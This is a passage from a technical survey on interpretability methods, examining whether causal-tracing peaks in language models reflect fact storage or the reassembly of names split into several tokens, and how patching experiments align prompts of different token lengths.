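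Peng and colleagues compared the whole next-token distribution using KL divergence instead of scoring an answer token. They chose this because their model rarely ranked the correct fact near the top. Only 65 of 21,919 CounterFact prompts passed their check of what the model knew. KL divergence keeps prompts that other scores would exclude, but it counts any change in the prediction, even one unrelated to the fact.

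### How a vocabulary entry changes a string's probability

Comparing facts with one-token answers to facts with split answers raises a further problem, because models tend to give a string more probability when it is a single token. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues measured this effect. For a string v, they define

ψ(v) = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v)

where Y₁ is the average log probability that a model gives the string when its tokeniser has v as one entry, and Y₀ is the average for the same model trained with a tokeniser that lacks v. The average covers the contexts in which the string occurs. For a split string, the probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. A perfect model would have ψ = 0, since the text is the same in both cases.

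No model has both tokenisers, so researchers can observe only one of the two terms for any string. Lesci and colleagues got around this by using the order in which byte-pair encoding adds entries. With a limit of 32,000, the last string to get in and the first to miss out are about equally frequent, and only the arbitrary limit separates them. The team took a window of 5,000 strings around the limit and fitted

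Y = α + β × rank / 1000 + ψ × W + error

where W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope β captures the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the limit. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting embeddings), the average log probability at the limit was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. This gap of 2.88 corresponds to a factor of about 17 in probability. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The gap shrank early in training and then slowly grew. All the models were small and trained on English text, and the estimates are averages for strings near the limit, so they may not apply to a famous city in a large model.

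The experiment doesn't measure recovery, because Lesci and colleagues restored no internal states. In the simplest case, the effect they found wouldn't change recovery at all. If splitting an answer divides its probability by the same factor f in all three runs, then

(P(patched)/f − P(corrupted)/f) / (P(clean)/f − P(corrupted)/f) = Recovery

because f cancels. The indirect effect does shrink by the factor f, so a study that reports average indirect effects would find weaker results for split answers even if the patches worked equally well. Recovery would change if f differed between the clean and corrupted runs, which these experiments didn't test. Selection can also skew the comparison: a rule that keeps only facts above a certain clean probability will admit more one-token answers.

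Scoring only the first piece can favour split answers. The first piece is always at least as probable as the whole answer, because the whole answer's probability is the first piece's probability multiplied by factors of at most 1. A split answer may therefore pass a probability threshold based on "T" or "United" alone.

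## Does the peak at the last subject token show where a fact is stored?

The peak alone can't show where a fact is stored. It shows that a clean state at the last subject token is enough to bring the answer back. MLPs at that position may already have recalled the fact, so that the state contains it, or the state may only identify the subject, and the model uses it to retrieve the fact later, in higher layers or at another position. Later experiments suggest that models both assemble names and recall properties at the last subject token, but none of them separates these two processes for split names.

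### The case for storage

Meng and colleagues hypothesise that each middle-layer MLP takes in a state that encodes the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, so any of them could store any fact.

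To test the role of the MLPs, they repeated the trace with the MLPs at the last subject token frozen. They first recorded the outputs of these MLPs in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at layer l as usual, but forced every later MLP at that position to give its recorded output. If m*(i, j) is the recorded output at layer j, the state at a higher layer k is

h(i, k) = h_clean(i, l) + Σ [a(i, j) + m*(i, j)], summed over j from l + 1 to k

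In an ordinary patched run, the model recomputes each MLP output from the restored state, so the gap between the indirect effects with and without frozen MLPs shows how much the recomputed outputs matter. Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of clean states from the lowest layers, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues placed this change at around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and saw no such change when they froze attention instead. They concluded that the middle MLPs must process a clean low-layer state for the model to recall the fact, and that this recall has already happened in a state from a higher layer.

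They also tested the hypothesis by changing weights. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, their editing method ROME first averages the MLP's internal activations at the last subject token over several short texts that end with the name. This average, k, serves as a lookup key. Gradient descent then finds an MLP output v that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, ROME changes the MLP's output matrix W so that it maps k to v and disturbs other associations as little as possible:

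Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C describes how the inputs to this matrix vary in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the remaining error, v − Wk. On 7,500 false facts, the results were as follows:

| Method | New answer beats the true one | Same test on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning the MLP in layer 1 | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
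| ROME in layer 18 | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning differs from ROME in method as well as location, so the table doesn't show that layer 18 is special. Meng and colleagues' sweep, which applied ROME at each combination of layer and token, is more relevant. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18. Edits at other tokens generalised poorly, affected unrelated subjects, or both.

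The follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads each change over the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where its own frozen-MLP test showed a large gap. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases and 88.6% of paraphrases. Edits to late MLPs or to attention did considerably worse. On average, then, the places that tracing picks out are good places to edit.

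### The case for name assembly

An edit needs a key that identifies the subject. Before the model has combined the pieces of "Needle", the state at "le" may closely resemble the state at "le" in other words, so an edit there could affect those words too or fail when the landmark appears in a new context. Edits should therefore work best where the name is complete, even if the model stores the original fact elsewhere. ROME also doesn't need to locate the original fact, because gradient descent produces an output strong enough to make the model output "Paris" whatever the other layers contribute.

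The frozen-MLP test is ambiguous for a similar reason, because MLPs at the last piece also help to combine the pieces. Freezing them in a causal trace could do the same kind of damage as the deletions in Llama 2 7B, which left split words less well assembled and cost the model correct answers about countries with split names. The two readings differ in what the MLPs above the restored layer still have to do for a split name:

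| Restored clean state | If MLPs here also recall the fact | If MLPs here only help assemble the name |
|---|---|---|
| Has gathered the pieces but not combined them | Combine the pieces, recall the fact | Combine the pieces |
| Represents the name but not the fact | Recall the fact | Nothing |
| Represents the name and the fact | Nothing | Nothing |

In both columns, freezing the MLPs should do more damage when the restored state comes from a lower layer. The columns differ only in where the damage stops. In the lowest layers, the test reveals little about split names, because restoring a clean fragment there recovers little of the answer whether or not the MLPs are frozen.

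Freezing also does more than remove the MLPs' contribution. The recorded outputs come from a noisy name, so they may push the restored state towards a different subject. One-token subjects would make a cleaner test if they didn't share this problem, because they have no pieces to combine and a gap would have to come from something else. Meng and colleagues averaged the frozen-MLP results over all their subjects without separating them by length.

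### Does the timing fit?

GPT-2 XL is one of the twelve models for which Busigin and Pinter measured how long reassembly takes, so its tracing peak can be compared directly with their depths. GPT-J is another, although for three and four pieces the table gives the range over all six models with rotary position encoding:

| | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | GPT-J (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-piece words | Layer 7 | Layer 1 |
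| Three-piece words | Layer 14 | Layers 2–5 |
| Four-piece words | Layer 17 | Layers 5–6 |
| Largest average effect of one state | Layer 15 | |
| MLPs stop mattering in the frozen-MLP test | Around layer 18 | After layer 8 |

In GPT-2 XL, the peak is at layer 15, between the depths at which the model assembles names split into three and four pieces, so assembly alone could produce it. Once the state represents the name, restoring it should help until later positions have taken information from it. Restoring attention outputs at the end of the prompt works best in a window centred on layer 32, which suggests that much of this transfer happens well after layer 15.

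The frozen-MLP results are a better test of timing because they show up to which layer the MLPs at that position remain necessary. In GPT-2 XL, they are necessary until around layer 18, which is so close to the depth at which the model reassembles four-piece words that recall and reassembly are hard to tell apart. GPT-J reassembles two-piece words by layer 1, but its MLPs remain necessary until about layer 8, two layers beyond the latest depth for four-piece words in any rotary model. The MLPs in the upper part of that range probably do more than join the pieces of short words, which favours recall.

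But names may take more layers to assemble than words. To identify "Autonomous University of Madrid", an example subject from Hase and colleagues, a model has to combine four words, some of which may themselves be split. Nobody has measured assembly depth for such names with Busigin and Pinter's method. The closest case in the literature is a planted trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied. An 8-billion-parameter model combined the trigger's nine pieces in layers 3 to 7. If GPT-J needs two or three more layers for a long name than for a four-piece word, assembly alone could account for the whole range. The measured depths also come from artificially split words, and reassembly may continue past the 80% mark.

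*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes both steps in GPT-J. Attention in the early layers gathers the name into a single vector at the last subject token, and the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 then read this vector and add memories. The paper's "recognizing and chunking" remark about early attention is about the first step. No experiment in the paper isolates chunking, but if the remark is correct, a trace of attention in GPT-J partly shows where the model recognises a name rather than where it stores a fact.

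### Names in which an earlier word decides

Meng and colleagues' traces of "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame de Montesson" are exceptions to the usual peak at the last subject token, because the first word of each name is decisive. For one of the last two names, restoring the state at the final token lowered the answer's probability. Another of their examples shows only a weak effect at the last subject token and no stronger effect elsewhere in the name. They present these as representative exceptions but don't give a count of such cases.

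Comparing NTFS with Windows Media Player is especially useful because the two prompts are very similar and have the same answer, Microsoft. The decisive position is the last letter of NTFS but the first word of Windows Media Player. The effect thus appears where the model has enough of the name to answer, which in many names happens to be the end.

This counts against the purely mechanical explanation that the final position of a name always produces a peak. It also contradicts the strict storage hypothesis, which places recall at the last subject token. The result is consistent with a looser version, in which MLPs recall properties of the subject at whatever position first identifies it. Name assembly explains it equally well, since a model that recognises "Mitsubishi" can retrieve Tokyo without "Electric".

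"Madame de Montesson" is a different kind of exception. "Montesson" is rare enough that GPT-2's tokeniser almost certainly splits it, so the model had pieces to combine at the end of the name, but the trace depends mainly on the title "Madame". The question was where she died, and "Madame" suggests France without identifying the woman. GPT-2 XL may have based its answer on the title, as in the heuristic prompts that Saynova and colleagues separated from exact recall. The trace would then be weak evidence of where the model stores facts about her, or whether it stores any.

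### Does editing confirm the location?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that place should work better than editing elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on individual facts instead of comparing averages. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They then compared each edit's success with the recovery from restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

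At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. Edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in success they could predict from the layer, from the tracing effect, or from both:

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
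| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Adding the tracing result to the choice of layer explained another 0.1% of the variance in editing success. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since success varied little across most layers. ROME scored an average of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The layer probably explained a high share of the variance because results were poorer at the last one.

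A ceiling can't fully explain why tracing adds so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2%. The strongest link, where tracing added about 3%, appeared in a task built to resemble tracing, in which fine-tuning had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. The results also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers used the effect at the last subject token instead of the highest effect at any token.

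Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. On this view, tracing shows where a state carries information during a run, and editing shows where changing the weights can control the output. ROME's success in editing layer 18 of GPT-2 XL is then weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

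Hase and colleagues' results remove one argument that the tracing peak shows where a fact is stored, but they don't favour a particular alternative. They don't prove that the peak is a tokenisation artefact, because the study kept each subject's split fixed and didn't compare facts by number of pieces. The lack of correlation between tracing results and edit success could arise if tracing located every fact perfectly and edits worked almost anywhere, if the peaks marked where the model had assembled a name from its pieces, or if random error scattered the peaks across layers. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better on average at this token than at others.

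### What the state contains when the model reads it

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran models on prompts without adding noise, but blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers. If the answer's probability falls, the blocked connection was carrying information the model uses to predict the answer. They tested GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly.

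Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

To find out what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to it and listed the 50 most likely tokens. They calculated what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words and word fragments. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above the share at the first subject token or at the end of the prompt. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

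This is better evidence for recall than the tracing peak, because words like "Marvel" go beyond the name itself. But it doesn't rule out assembly, because a vector that merely represents a name may already lie close to related words. The embeddings of the pieces showed some sign of this before any layer had processed them. The highest-scoring piece of each subject averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, but when Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the pieces first, the scores were only 4.1% and 11.5%. Most of the related words must therefore enter through later processing. The related words also aren't all facts about the subject. The list for the Indonesian president Sukarno, for example, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

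Geva and colleagues set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero at the last subject token and traced most of this enrichment to MLPs in the early layers. This test has the same ambiguity as freezing the MLPs. If the model needs an early MLP to turn "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" into the sprinter Pietro Mennea, zeroing that MLP's output will also remove words related to him, even if another component supplies them.

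The final step raises a different problem for the storage hypothesis. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer from the subject's state, and many of these heads encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. These heads act at the end of the prompt, so at least part of the model's factual information may be stored in attention weights used there, and the last subject token would supply the input to this lookup. A causal trace would still show a strong effect at the subject, because the lookup needs that input.

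### Attention in Qwen models

Choe and colleagues repeated the frozen-output test on other families of models, using 100 correctly completed facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, freezing the early MLPs substantially reduced the effect of restored states, as it had in the original experiment. The results were harder to interpret for their Qwen and DeepSeek models, both of which are based on Qwen. In these models, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect, concentrated in the fourth layer, but freezing attention hardly reduced the effect of restored states.

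Choe and colleagues infer that freezing doesn't suppress attention enough. Another possible explanation is that early attention layers assemble the name from its pieces. A clean state restored just above those layers would then already contain the assembled name, so freezing attention in later layers would change little. Restoring the attention outputs would still help, because they bring in clean information about the earlier pieces. An effect in the fourth layer also fits the depths that Busigin and Pinter found for three-piece words in models with rotary encoding, which Qwen uses. No one has tested this by tracing whole and split versions of the same names in Qwen.

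Choe and colleagues suppressed attention more thoroughly by setting its output at the last subject token to zero over five neighbouring layers, then did the same with the MLPs. They calculated the share of the model's 50 most likely tokens that resembled words associated with the subject, using a similarity measure so that synonyms counted. In the Qwen-based models, early attention contributed more than the MLPs, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models concentrate factual associations in attention.

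The test doesn't support that conclusion. Information from "The", "Space" and "Need" can reach "le" only through attention. If attention's output at "le" is zero throughout the first five layers, the state there can't represent the landmark during those layers, and the model has to compensate in later layers or work without that information. The score would fall even if every fact about the Space Needle were in MLP weights. The test shows that Qwen models depend on early attention at this position, which both fact storage and name assembly would predict.

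### Identity can be available long before the answer

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) separates the two more directly by comparing the subject's position with the end of the prompt. Agarwal swapped states between undamaged prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". One patch copied the state at "Japan" to the position of "France", and the other copied the state at the last position of the prompt. A patch succeeded if it changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". The test covered 83 pairs of prompts in four models, and it included facts as well as tasks such as past tenses and plurals.

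In early and middle layers, patches at the subject succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, while patches at the end of the prompt succeeded in about 2.4%, or two of the 83 pairs. The pattern reversed in late layers, where patches at the end succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases and patches at the subject in 2% to 4%.

Separate tests at the end of the prompt showed when the kind of question and the identity of the subject took control of the answer there. Agarwal tested every second layer and required a success rate above 40% in two tested layers in a row:

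| Model | Layers | Kind of question takes control | Subject takes control | Subject patches give way to final-position patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

The order matches what Geva and colleagues found by blocking attention. In another test, Agarwal copied the last token's state from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. Copying it in the middle layers most often produced "French". The copied state had changed the question from capital to language, but the model still took the country from the position of "France". The answer therefore wasn't fixed at the end of the prompt until late in the network.

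Agarwal describes this as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The experiment supports "delayed routing" better than "not delayed knowledge". If "France" and "Japan" are single tokens, a patch at the bottom of the network succeeds by construction, as it does in causal tracing, before any layer could have retrieved the fact that Tokyo is the capital. In the middle layers, a successful patch shows that the rest of the model can still produce "Tokyo" from the state at "Japan". By then, the state may contain "Tokyo", or it may only identify the country.

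The paper doesn't report how many tokens each subject has, but near-perfect success in the earliest layers suggests that most have only one. For split names, the success rate should instead rise as the model combines the pieces, and a researcher could mistake that rise for a fact appearing at the last subject token.

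## How can prompts be compared when their words split into different numbers of pieces?

Researchers compare such prompts in four main ways: keeping only pairs of equal length, matching the pieces from the right, matching them from the left, or treating each name as a single span. For split words, matching from the right is usually safest because it includes the last piece, where models tend to assemble the word. But for names of several words, it can leave out the word that decides the answer.

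The original noise procedure avoids this problem because the clean and corrupted runs process the same text, so each position matches itself. The problem arises when a researcher copies a state from one prompt into a different one, because each patch needs a source position to copy from and a target position to copy to. Suppose the tokeniser splits the names in "Ljubljana is the capital of" and "Tbilisi is the capital of" into "L", "jub", "ljana" and "T", "bilisi" (invented splits). If the researcher matches positions by number, "ljana" lines up with "is", and every later word is off by one. Matching the later words by their role in the sentence corrects this offset, but the three pieces of one name still have no natural one-to-one match with the two pieces of the other.

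### Keeping only pairs of equal length

The simplest rule is to discard every pair whose names differ in token count, as Zhang and Nanda did for their factual prompts. A stricter version is to build all prompts from one template, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) calls full alignment. One of the paper's tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Every noun and every year has the same number of tokens, so each position has the same role in every prompt.

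This alignment works only with the tokenisers it was built for. GPT-2 splits the years into two pairs of digits, and its smallest version solved all the prompts. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so a prompt that stops after "17" is unnatural input for it. Llama 3's accuracy was 0%, and Haklay and colleagues ran the task only on GPT-2.

The filter also changes which names remain. If a share s(k) of the names has k pieces, two names drawn at random have equal lengths with probability

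P(equal) = s(1)² + s(2)² + s(3)² + …

Suppose 40% of names have one piece, 30% have two, 20% have three and 10% have four. If names are paired at random, the share of pairs with equal piece counts is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the filter removes 70% of pairs. One-piece names rise from 40% to 53% of the sample, while four-piece names, for which splitting matters most, fall from 10% to 3%.

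Even when two names split into the same number of pieces, the pieces at a given position can play different roles. In Zhang and Nanda's pair of "The Eiffel Tower" and "Kinkakuji Temple", each name takes up five positions in GPT-2. If "Temple" is one piece, "Kinkakuji" must have four, so "The" lines up with the first fragment of "Kinkakuji". "Tower" and "Temple" match well at the end, so comparing the last subject token is reasonable for this pair, but a score at the first position mixes an article with the start of a name.

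### Matching from the left or from the right

Suppose the source name has pieces q₁ to q_m and the target name has pieces p₁ to p_n. Both matching rules replace as many states as the shorter name has pieces:

- From the left, the state at p_i comes from q_i, for i from 1 to min(m, n).
- From the right, the state at p_n comes from q_m, the state at p_n−1 comes from q_m−1, and so on.

If the researcher copies "Ljubljana" into the prompt about Tbilisi, the rules give different patches:

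| Target position | Source, matched from the left | Source, matched from the right |
|---|---|---|
| T | L | jub |
| bilisi | jub | ljana |
| Source piece left out | ljana | L |

In layers where the model has already assembled the name, the state at "ljana" represents Ljubljana. Matching from the right puts that state at the end of the target name, so the model may well answer "Slovenia". Matching from the left copies only the states at "L" and "jub", which contain no information from "ljana" because it comes after them. The patch can then fail even though the source run represents the city, and a researcher might conclude that the name's states have no influence at that layer.

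The loss is smaller if the model already recognises the city from "Ljub". In the lowest layers, neither rule works well because each copies only part of the name, either "L" and "jub" or "jub" and "ljana". The two rules should therefore differ most in the layers after the model has combined the pieces, where causal-tracing effects often peak.

In the opposite direction, the source has two pieces and the target has three:

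| Target position | Source, matched from the left | Source, matched from the right |
|---|---|---|
| L | T | unchanged |
| jub | bilisi | T |
| ljana | bilisi not copied here; unchanged | bilisi |

Matching from the left now copies the assembled "Tbilisi" but puts it in the middle of the target name. The state at "ljana" is unchanged and still represents Ljubljana after assembly, so later positions can get information about the old name from it. Matching from the right replaces that state and leaves only "L" from the old name. Left matching lines up the two last pieces only when the names have the same number of pieces. With the invented shares above, it would fail to line them up in 70% of random pairs.

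Names of several words can reverse this preference. In Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive state was at "Windows". If each of the three words is one piece and the target has two pieces, matching from the right omits "Windows", while matching from the left keeps it. The better rule depends on where the model has enough information to recognise the name, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

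David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, match the pieces from the right. They gave models a redefined order of the weekdays and asked which day follows a given one. They then replaced the state at that weekday with the state of another weekday from the same context, and checked whether the model named the day that follows the other weekday. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters did so for all 42 ordered pairs of days in each of two redefined orders, a score of 1.00. A random vector of the same length as the real state scored 0.14, which is chance for seven days.

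The random vector control shows that not just any state of that size would change the answer. It doesn't test the matching rule, because the researchers wrote both vectors into the same positions. Testing the rule would require comparing left and right matching on names that split into different numbers of pieces. There are few such cases among the weekdays, because Gemma's tokeniser probably keeps most of these common words whole, and the two rules give the same patch for one-piece names.

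In another control, David and Fomin wrote the source state one position away from the weekday. In early layers, up to about a fifth of the way through the network, the misplaced state still changed the answer. A little before the halfway point, only a state written at the correct position changed it. An alignment error of one position might therefore go unnoticed in early layers and remove the effect in later ones. They ran this control at only two of the layers where the patch works, so the depth at which this changes is approximate.

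Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, match the pieces of two differing spans from the left, up to the length of the shorter span. They wrote each problem in two versions, a direct translation from English and a localised version with regional names, places, currencies and numerals. In the Egyptian version, for example, "Lloyd" became "Metwally" and dollars became pounds. They then selected problems that a Gemma 4 model solved in only one version and copied the model's states at the changed words from one version to the other.

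They measured how many patched runs gave the correct answer and how far each patch moved the model's internal states towards the source run. If d is the distance between the states of two runs, the second measure is

Gain = 1 − d(patched, source) / d(target, source)

Both figures come from the best layer:

| Source of the copied states | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words in the same problem | 54.7% | 0.31 |
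| Changed words in a different problem | 52.3% | 0.31 |
| Unrelated words, same number of tokens | 35.7% | 0.22 |

The changed words clearly matter more than unrelated ones. But states from the wrong problem worked almost as well as states from the right one, so Abo Mokh and colleagues leave open whether the patch transfers the identity of a particular name or some general feature of the version. The matching rule may also have reduced the right problem's advantage, because whenever the source name had more pieces than the target, the patch omitted the source name's last piece, whose state was most likely to identify the name.

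The task would limit that advantage under any rule, because the total price of the eggs doesn't depend on whether the farmer is called Lloyd or Metwally. Abo Mokh and colleagues recorded the number of source, target and patched tokens in every case but don't report results by these counts. A separate result for spans of equal length would show how much the rule matters.

### Treating a name as one span

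A span groups all pieces of a name under one label, so the researcher no longer has to pair individual pieces across prompts. Haklay and colleagues use spans to find circuits, the small sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. They label "war" as "Subject" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and give "Black Plague" the same label in another prompt, where the analysis treats both words as one position. A schema lists a dataset's labels in the order they occur.

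Their method scores connections, called edges, instead of whole states. Patching every edge would take too long, so they estimate each edge's effect from a gradient. For an edge within one position, the estimate is

g(e) ≈ (z* − z)ᵀ ∇M

where z is the output of the component at the start of the edge, z* is the same output in the altered prompt, and ∇M describes how the score M responds to small changes at the other end. The researchers extended this to attention edges, which connect different positions. For each pair of spans, they added up all the edge scores between the pieces of one span and the pieces of the other, and then averaged these sums over the prompts. From the averages, they built the circuit step by step, always adding the connected edge with the largest absolute score.

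Adding scores from different positions can hide effects, because positive and negative scores cancel. Haklay and colleagues showed this for whole prompts in the smallest GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about John and Mary as Zhang and Nanda. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples with the same method changed 3.9%. A similar comparison showed that edges with small effects at many positions can outrank an edge with a large effect at one position.

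Both errors can recur inside a span, because the method also adds up scores there. If the same edge has scores of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.05 at the three pieces of a name (invented values), the span's score is 0.15. Three scores of 0.10 add up to 0.30 and would outrank a single score of 0.25 for a one-piece name. When both names are split, the sum has a term for each pair of positions, so a connection from a three-piece name to a later two-piece name has six terms.

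A span also hides how the model combines the pieces of a name. When attention at "le" draws on "Need", both pieces are in the same span. The schema turns this into a connection from the subject to itself, so the circuit doesn't show which piece received the information.

In the year task, circuits that distinguished positions were about as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. One measure of faithfulness was how often the circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. The researchers also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. When they told Claude which tokens most influenced the model being studied, its schemas produced circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas.

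The year task provides some evidence that a span can be too broad. The human schema put the first two and last two digits of the starting year in separate spans, as did the automatic schema that used information about influential tokens. An automatic schema without that information put all four digits in one span, and its small circuits were less faithful, although its larger ones did better. But the two halves of a year have different roles in this task, unlike "Need" and "le". The experiments hardly test split names, because the people's names and the professions in the other tasks are single tokens.

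Spans must also occur in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse sentences with "Mary and John" separately from those with "John and Mary" whenever the two names had different roles. The same restriction would apply to prompts in languages with different word orders.

### Dividing by the number of patched tokens

Comparing groups of words raises a related problem, because some groups contain more tokens than others. Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, correct for this by division. They reordered the words of math problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which have fairly free word order, without changing the meaning. For the patching experiment, they chose 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that Gemma 2 9B solved in the original order but not in the new one. They then copied states from the original run for one group of words at a time,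 such as numbers, verbs or punctuation.

The restoration rate is the share of problems that the model solved again after the patch. The restoration efficiency for a group is

Efficiency = number of problems restored / number of tokens patched

Phrases that combine a quantity with an item, such as "three cups of chicken feed" (translated from the paper), had the highest restoration rate in both languages. These phrases contain many tokens, which by itself tends to raise the rate, and the division is meant to remove this advantage.

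The correction is fair only if every token contributes about equally, as two invented cases show:

| Pieces per word | Each piece restores 5% of problems: rate | Efficiency | One piece restores 20%, the others none: rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The table assumes one patched word per problem, and in the first case it also assumes that the pieces restore different problems. Dividing by the number of pieces gives the right answer in that case, 0.05 per piece at every length. In the second case, which resembles a split name after assembly, the efficiency falls from 0.20 to 0.05 although the word is equally important in every row. With four pieces, both cases have the same rate and the same efficiency, so telling them apart requires patching each piece separately, even if both measures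 are reported.

Dividing by the number of patched tokens can't move the peak for one group of words to another layer, because that number is the same at every layer. This error therefore doesn't affect the finding that efficiency was highest between layers 5 and 25. It can affect comparisons between groups, as well as comparisons between Hindi and Malayalam if the tokeniser splits words into more pieces in one of them.

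Nhayakkat and colleagues copied states to "the corresponding position" in the reordered problem but don't define the term. If it means the same word in its new place, most pieces should match one to one, since the two versions contain the same words. If it means the same position number, the patch often puts one word's state at a different word's position. Even under the first reading, the copied state comes from a different context, because different words preceded that word in the original order.

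### Comparing languages

Comparisons between languages combine all of these problems, because the same name can differ greatly in length from one language to another. In the standard text encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Georgian letter takes three. A tokeniser that starts from bytes therefore begins with seven units for "Tbilisi" and 21 for the same name in Georgian script. Merging reduces both numbers, but it shortens text in a rare script less.

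As an invented example, suppose a name splits into two pieces in English and six in another script. An equal-length filter would discard the pair. Matching from the left would fill only the first two of the six positions with English states and leave the other four, including the last, unchanged. The six-piece name would also receive three times as much total squared noise as the English name. Dividing by the number of pieces would make its score a third as high for the same restoration rate.

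Layers are hard to compare for the same reason. In Busigin and Pinter's test, Llama 2 7B took four layers longer to reassemble English words split into six pieces than words split into two. If this carried over to other scripts, restoring the last piece would start to recover the correct answer several layers later for the name with more pieces, even if the model stored the fact in the same place for both languages. This delay could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the fact separately for each language.

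Grammar can also change which piece comes last. In Turkish, "the capital of France" is "Fransa'nın başkenti", with the possessive ending "-nın" attached to the name. If the tokeniser separates the ending, the researcher has to decide whether the last subject token is the end of "Fransa", where the name is complete, or the end of "nın", which also carries grammatical information. An English prompt with "France" at the end of the phrase has no equivalent of the second position.

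*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) nevertheless finds highly consistent patterns across languages in multilingual models, with the early site in the MLPs at the last subject token. In mT5, the first subject token also matters, though slightly less. mT5's encoder lets each position attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so even the first piece of a name can draw on the whole name. The first token's effect may therefore reflect the architecture, or it may come partly from one-token subjects if the averages count them as both first and last.

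*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traces facts about cities in four large models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. In each model, the effects appear in similar layers for all the languages. The paper concludes that the models store these facts in approximately the same parts regardless of language. But it also suggests that the middle-layer effect at the subject may correspond to "entity resolution", or identifying which place the name refers to. If so, the agreement in the middle layers shows that names become usable at similar depths across languages, but it is little evidence of where the models store the facts.

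Neither comparison settles whether splitting affects the results. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* averages over pairs of countries and cities and describes no control for the number of pieces in its traces. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* presents averaged traces, including some by language, but an average for one language can still mix short and long names. Similar averages could arise because the names had similar lengths, because the number of pieces has little effect in these models, or because the effect is too small to see. For example, the same delay of four layers would be only 5% of the depth of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Comparing names with the same number of pieces in each language would remove the difference in length, but it would also favour well-known names in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces.

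## Which experiments separate the effect of splitting from the effect of meaning?

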